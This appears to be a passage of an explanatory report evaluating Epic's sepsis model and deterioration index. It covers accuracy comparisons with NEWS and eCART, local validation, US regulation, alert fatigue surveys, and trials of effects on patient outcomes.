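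The two findings are compatible, since one team counted alerts and the other measured how well they separated patients. Wong's team did not report how many patients lost a useful alert. The Tufts figure may overstate the harm, because every hidden alert follows one that staff have already seen. Hiding later alerts does little harm if a nurse examined the patient after the first one and kept watching, but if the nurse dismissed it at a glance, the patient goes most of a day without another alert. Longer silent periods, such as the 24 hours used at Ochsner, increase the danger. A hospital can check its own rule by counting the sepsis cases whose only timely alert fell in a silent period.

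### The Epic Deterioration Index

Epic's deterioration index covers a wider range of emergencies than the sepsis model. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared it with five other scores on 362,926 encounters at seven Yale New Haven hospitals between 2019 and 2023. Two of the five, eCART and the Rothman Index, are also commercial AI models. The other three, NEWS, NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), are rule-based.

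The researchers counted a patient as deteriorating if they died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care, which happened in 4.6% of encounters. To give each encounter equal weight regardless of its length, they took the score at one random moment in each, rather than the highest score, and checked whether the patient deteriorated within 24 hours. They repeated this sampling 100 times.

NEWS has standard cut-offs of 5 for moderate risk and 7 for high risk. The researchers matched the other scores to NEWS's sensitivity at the lower cut-off and its specificity at the higher one.

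| Score | AUROC | Positive predictive value, moderate risk | Positive predictive value, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% |

Epic's index had the lowest positive predictive value at both levels, lower even than NEWS, which a nurse can calculate on paper. At the moderate level, over whole hospital stays, the index flagged 33.5% of patients and caught 82% of those who deteriorated. NEWS flagged 31.8% and caught 84%. eCART caught about as many as NEWS but flagged only 20.3% of patients.

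At the high-risk level, the comparison with NEWS is less clear-cut when one counts whole stays. Of the patients the index flagged, 24% deteriorated, compared with 22% of those NEWS flagged. However, the index flagged fewer patients and missed 2,271 more deteriorations than NEWS did. Its median warning time was one hour, compared with eight for NEWS. One hour leaves little time to act before the patient needs intensive care.

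Edelson and Churpek hold patents on eCART, the top performer, and receive royalties. Edelson is also affiliated with the company AgileMD and has equity in it. These financial interests are a good reason to want an independent team to confirm eCART's lead. They cast less doubt on the finding that NEWS beat Epic's index, since NEWS is free, though a weak result for Epic also helps a competitor.

Other evidence on NEWS is mixed. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that Epic's index appeared to beat it in studies at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration, and staff who could see the index may have called the team because of it, which would make its predictions come true. The Yale study has a milder version of this problem, because staff could see Epic's scores, while the researchers calculated NEWS and eCART afterwards.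 The results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, so the effect was probably small. None of this evidence shows how often doctors were already worried about the patients the scores flagged.

### Who should test the models

In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial on the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) stressed the importance of external validation. They were concerned that complex tools "may present insurmountable barriers to local external validation," as quoted in a reader's comment on *Don't trust people selling their methods* (2023), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. According to the University of Michigan, Singh called for more regulatory oversight and for open-source models that outsiders can test and hospitals can switch off. Five years later, he and the rest of Wong's team advised every hospital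 adopting the second version to test it locally.

The results so far support that advice. Even within Yale's health system, the AUROC of Epic's deterioration index ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 between hospitals. Tuning is another reason to follow the advice, since two hospitals that have tuned the sepsis model no longer run quite the same model. A validation also becomes less reliable as patients and treatment habits change. Wong's team cite a 2023 paper titled *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

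Local tests can be imprecise when they include few sepsis cases. If a hospital has 100 cases and the model catches 60, the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity runs from about 50% to 70%. A small hospital may need a long time to collect even that many cases, so it would do better to start from a large external study and use its own data to set the threshold and watch for serious failures.

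Paige Nong and colleagues found in a 2025 study that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models and that 61% of those tested them for accuracy on their own data, Healthcare Dive reports. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to run these tests. The researchers suggest that hospitals may skip tests for reasons including cost, a lack of technical staff and a belief that nobody requires them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

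In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a newer report from the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), 82% of hospitals with predictive models said they had tested at least some for accuracy in 2024. The share that had tested all or most rose from 63% to 71% in a year. These figures are self-reported, come from a survey that about half of the hospitals contacted answered, and cover billing and scheduling tools as well as clinical ones. A hospital could answer yes without having tested its sepsis alert or counted how often it fires.

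### US regulation in late 2026

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards these alerts as medical devices. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software, provided that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation on guidance issued in January, counts software as a device function if it detects sepsis and alerts staff. It treats alerts about deterioration based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings the same way. The agency reasons that people under time pressure are more likely to trust an automated suggestion without checking it. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the guidance keeps many of the agency's earlier policies.

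Hospitals have used such tools without FDA clearance. Edelson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FDA had cleared only two AI early warning scores, the Rothman Index and their own eCART, and that Epic's more widely available index had not gone through formal vetting.

From January 2025, a separate federal rule required certified record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). This information included the data behind the model, its known risks, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. ONC dropped this "model card" requirement in a rule it finalized in October 2026, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). Most of that rule takes effect on December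 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

ONC argues in its rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that fewer certification requirements will leave developers more time for what hospitals need. Vendors may still publish model cards voluntarily. The cards were never a substitute for testing, since Epic's information sheet for the first sepsis model gave a much higher accuracy than the Michigan study found. But they told hospitals what data the developer had used and which patients the tool was meant for. Without them, a hospital that has no analysts of its own will find it harder to judge a model.

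## Studies of the alerts in use: staff responses and patient outcomes

The number of alerts a model produces can change within weeks even if the model and its threshold stay the same, as happened at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, researchers applied a threshold of 6 to scores from the first Epic Sepsis Model and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Between three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

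Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The share reached 21% because the model produced another 410 alerts a day, probably for sicker patients, many of them with COVID-19. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the model was wrong, since an accurate model should alert more often when more patients are at risk. The researchers did not check whether the extra alerts were correct. They noted that many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response to COVID-19.

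Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, while the number of alerts was rising. The timing suggests that the nurses who complained of too many alerts were reacting to a real increase, but nobody measured whether they had begun to miss true alerts.

### What staff say about the alerts

For *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* (2024), Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues interviewed five resident doctors and five nurses at UI Health in Chicago, which used the first version of Epic's model. Most were positive or neutral about the model. They liked the color coding and the option to order lab tests directly from the alert. But the alert did not clearly show why it had appeared, and staff could not reopen it after closing it, so nurses found it hard to discuss with doctors. Clinicians also described stress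 from constant alerts in intensive care and said alerts after surgery were too predictable to be useful.

All five clinicians who saw the alert once a day or less liked it. Of the five who saw it several times a day, one liked it, two were neutral and two disliked it. Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but ten people are too few to show that it did, and those who saw the alert more often may have worked on busier wards. Owoyemi and colleagues also report that experienced clinicians were more negative, but the evidence is very weak. One of the six people with up to two years of practice disliked the alert, as did one of the four with more.

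*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a survey of a larger group, conducted at Penn State's Hershey medical center in March 2022. Of the 80 trainees who knew the hospital's sepsis alert, 50 (62.5%) said excessive alerts caused alert fatigue. The alert used SIRS criteria, not a machine-learning model, and appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met the criteria. Only 92 of the 673 trainees surveyed replied, and those annoyed by the alert had more reason to do so. If only those 50 had this complaint, the true figure would be about 7% of all the trainees surveyed.

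Of the 67 trainees who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful, three-quarters said that alerts appeared for patients without sepsis, and over two-thirds said that they appeared for patients already on treatment. Some of the burden was avoidable even without a better model, because nearly half of the 80 trainees did not know how to silence the alert, and a third said that nurses also contacted them about the same alerts.

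Clinicians' complaints don't always match their behavior. Newton and colleagues interviewed Australian junior doctors, mostly about drug warnings and care reminders. The doctors often recognized an alert by its title or color and closed it at once without feeling fatigued. Others had stopped noticing some alerts, and one called them "part of the furniture." Some doctors paid closer attention to alerts about unstable patients, while others grew more tired of these alerts because complex patients set off so many. A sepsis model has the same problem, since the patients who most need attention also tend to set off the most alerts. Newton and colleagues recommend that researchers both count clinicians' clicks and ask them about fatigue.

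### How often staff dismiss alerts

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few published response rates for a machine-learning sepsis alert. The study covers the use of COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego, in two emergency departments. Nurses closed 5.9% of the alerts without responding and chose "Will Notify MD Immediately" for more than half. Their responses stayed consistent over five months. Each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month, so they had little opportunity to develop alert fatigue.

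Patients got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor than when they gave none of the three main responses. This does not prove that the alert sped up treatment. The difference was almost as large, about 19 hours, when nurses answered that sepsis treatment or testing was already in progress, and in those cases the alert could have contributed little. A likely explanation is that nurses gave both answers more often for patients who were visibly ill.

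The COMPOSER figures are also hard to compare with the 2% of screenings in which Ochsner's nurses started the sepsis protocol, because promising to call a doctor takes much less work than starting a protocol.

The Chicago clinicians said they dismissed alerts when they disagreed after assessing the patient, when a colleague was already evaluating the patient for sepsis, when the alert interrupted urgent care, or when they were not on the patient's main team. A rested and attentive doctor might dismiss an alert for any of these reasons, so the override rate is a poor measure of fatigue.

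To detect fatigue, researchers could look only at alerts that proved correct for patients whom nobody was yet treating. If staff responded to a smaller share of those alerts as the total number of alerts grew, that would be good evidence of fatigue. The evidence would be stronger if the hospital varied the number of alerts at random, because wards with many alerts also tend to have sicker patients and busier nurses.

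### Effects on patients

The best evidence that Epic's sepsis model can help patients comes from a randomized trial of the first version at MetroHealth in Cleveland. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which ran in the emergency department from August to December 2019. For 285 patients, an alert flagged the record and notified the department's pharmacist. For another 313, the software recorded the time of the alert but did not display the alert. When notified, the pharmacist ordered suitable blood tests, antibiotics and fluids, according to Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Sepsis notification system monitored by pharmacists improves patient outcomes*.

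Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others (p = 0.039). They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 (p = 0.011). Deaths (p = 0.086) and length of stay (p = 0.124) did not differ significantly. Overall use of antibiotics and fluids did not differ either, so there was no sign that false alerts led to needless treatment.

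The trial was small and took place in one department, where staff could see which patients had a flag. It also compared Epic's alert with standard care, so it can't show whether a SIRS alert sent to the same pharmacist would have worked as well. The independent comparison with SIRS described earlier measured accuracy and timing, not patient outcomes, so it can't show this either.

The MetroHealth result and the Michigan finding that the model had poor accuracy can both be true. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the MetroHealth trial, argued in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) that the Michigan team had asked how well the model performs, while his own had asked whether a physician does better with it. An alert that appears after a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis adds little to the diagnosis, but a pharmacist who sees it can still get antibiotics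 to the patient sooner.

The most careful study of the deterioration index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), covered four general wards at Stanford Hospital where a score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and physician. The two were then supposed to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above a cut-off with patients just below it. A patient whose score peaks at 66 is much like one whose score peaks at 64, but only the first sets off an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert and the meeting.

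Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold. At the threshold, the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest fell by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Gallo and colleagues found no such drop in data from before the program began, which supports the result. But the estimate is imprecise, and it was no longer statistically significant when they included patients more than nine points from the threshold. The share who died fell by an estimated 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point drop to a 5.6-point rise.

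Some of the improvement in the combined outcome could reflect a change in who handled the problem. Staff decide when to call the rapid response team, and a nurse and doctor who have just met about a patient may feel less need to call it.

RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey intended its alerts to increase calls to the rapid response team. A score of about 60 sent a notification directly to the team's phones. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study in NEJM AI of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the system, the share of high-risk stays with a response-team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

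The study's before-and-after comparison can't prove that the alerts drove the fall in deaths, because other things change over time, although Pennic (2026) writes in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that the study "proved" it. For example, Becker's Hospital Review reports that RWJBarnabas was also completing its move to Epic's record software around then. The odds of death fell 24% in the raw figures but 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill. More frequent vital-sign checks could also have caught more brief spikes in the score, which would have added healthier patients to the high-risk group and lowered its death rate even if no more patients survived.

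The size of the effect is another reason for caution. For every 100 high-risk stays, there were about 12 more response-team calls and 4 or 5 fewer deaths. If the extra calls explained the whole improvement, more than one in three of them would have saved a life, which is hard to believe. The alerts may still have saved lives, but probably fewer than 4 or 5 per 100 high-risk stays.

A similar problem affects *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a May 2026 preprint about Epic's sepsis model in one health system. The study used data from June 2023 to August 2024 to forecast outcomes for the next four months, when clinicians could see the model. It forecast that 1.82% of the 14,254 inpatient encounters in those months would end in death, but 1.21% did. That is about 87 deaths, or one-third, fewer than forecast among all inpatients, most of whom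 did not have sepsis.

An alert for a single condition is unlikely to have had such a large effect. In the unadjusted figures, the share of patients with sepsis also fell. A change in the mix of patients seems the simpler explanation for this, though early treatment may stop some infections from turning into sepsis. The four months also ended on December 26, before most of the winter, while the earlier period included a whole winter.

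### Who receives the alert

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California used the most intermediaries between the model and bedside staff. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes how nurses working remotely reviewed each alert from Kaiser's own model and contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the physician. Kaiser did not show bedside staff the scores, in order to limit alert fatigue.

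| Program | Who received the alert | Comparison | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth, Epic Sepsis Model | Emergency clinicians and pharmacist | Randomized | No significant difference |
| Stanford, Epic Deterioration Index | Patient's nurse and physician | Patients just above and below the threshold | No significant difference |
| RWJBarnabas, Epic Deterioration Index | Rapid response team | Before and after | 18.6%, down from 23.1% |
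| San Diego, COMPOSER | Emergency nurse | Forecast from earlier data | 9.5%, against 11.4% forecast |
| Kaiser, own model | Remote nurse, then response nurse | Hospitals with and without the program | 15.8%, against 20.4% |

The table can't show whether response teams prevent more deaths than pharmacists do, because the programs differed in their patients, their models and the way they counted deaths. The MetroHealth and Stanford studies compared patients whom the same staff treated over the same period, but both were too small to rule out a useful effect on deaths. Stanford's confidence interval includes a fall in deaths as large as the one at RWJBarnabas.

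Escobar cites a randomized trial in which Kollef and colleagues sent automated deterioration alerts to a rapid response team. Patients whose alerts the team saw had shorter stays but were no less likely to die or need intensive care, which counts against the idea that a dedicated team is enough.

Still, an imprecise model may help if the right people receive its alerts. In local testing at Stanford's threshold, about 20% of the alerts were correct and the model caught about 20% of the deteriorations, yet the program appears to have reduced emergencies. How much a false alert disrupts care depends on what the recipient would otherwise be doing. A bedside nurse who stops to check one takes time from other patients, whereas checking alerts is the main job of Kaiser's remote nurses. Kaiser's model produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 210 ward patients would have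 about six a day to review.

RWJBarnabas said it bypassed bedside nurses and attending doctors for similar reasons, to reduce their administrative burden and avoid delays. It also adjusted the alerts after finding them oversensitive, and blocked new ones for six hours after a rapid response or sepsis alert. Bedside staff can also be protected without a separate team. San Diego's emergency nurses responded to nearly every alert when they received fewer than two a month. By contrast, Escobar cites a hospital that automated NEWS and found that frontline nurses largely ignored it.

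A dedicated team can handle false alerts, but it can't help patients the model misses, and it can't gain much time if the alert arrives after doctors have started treatment. The first Epic Sepsis Model had both problems at Michigan, so a hospital there would have needed another way to find most untreated cases.

It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit in these programs came from the model. Besides introducing the alerts, Kaiser trained staff, provided response nurses around the clock and expanded palliative care. Escobar's team found no clear change in treatments or monitoring that could explain the lower death rate, and could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the RWJBarnabas study, said that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm."

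The MetroHealth and Stanford designs avoid part of this problem. General training and staffing were the same for patients with and without alerts, so they can't explain the difference between the two groups. But the alert always came with a pharmacist's attention or a meeting, and the researchers could not tell which part mattered. NEJM Journal Watch describes a larger trial of a different machine-learning system, which used nurses' notes and other documentation. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others. Random assignment makes it much more likely that the system caused the difference, but the trial only compared having this system with not having it.

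A hospital could isolate the effect of Epic's model by giving every ward the same training and response team, then randomly assigning some wards to use Epic's alerts and others to use NEWS. If patients in both groups did equally well, the hospital could keep the team and use the free score. The team would be the main expense either way. Kaiser dedicated the equivalent of 4.2 full-time response nurses to each hospital, according to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a summary by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). That is enough to keep one nurse on duty at all times, and it excludes the remote nurses, whose cost Kaiser spread over 21 hospitals.
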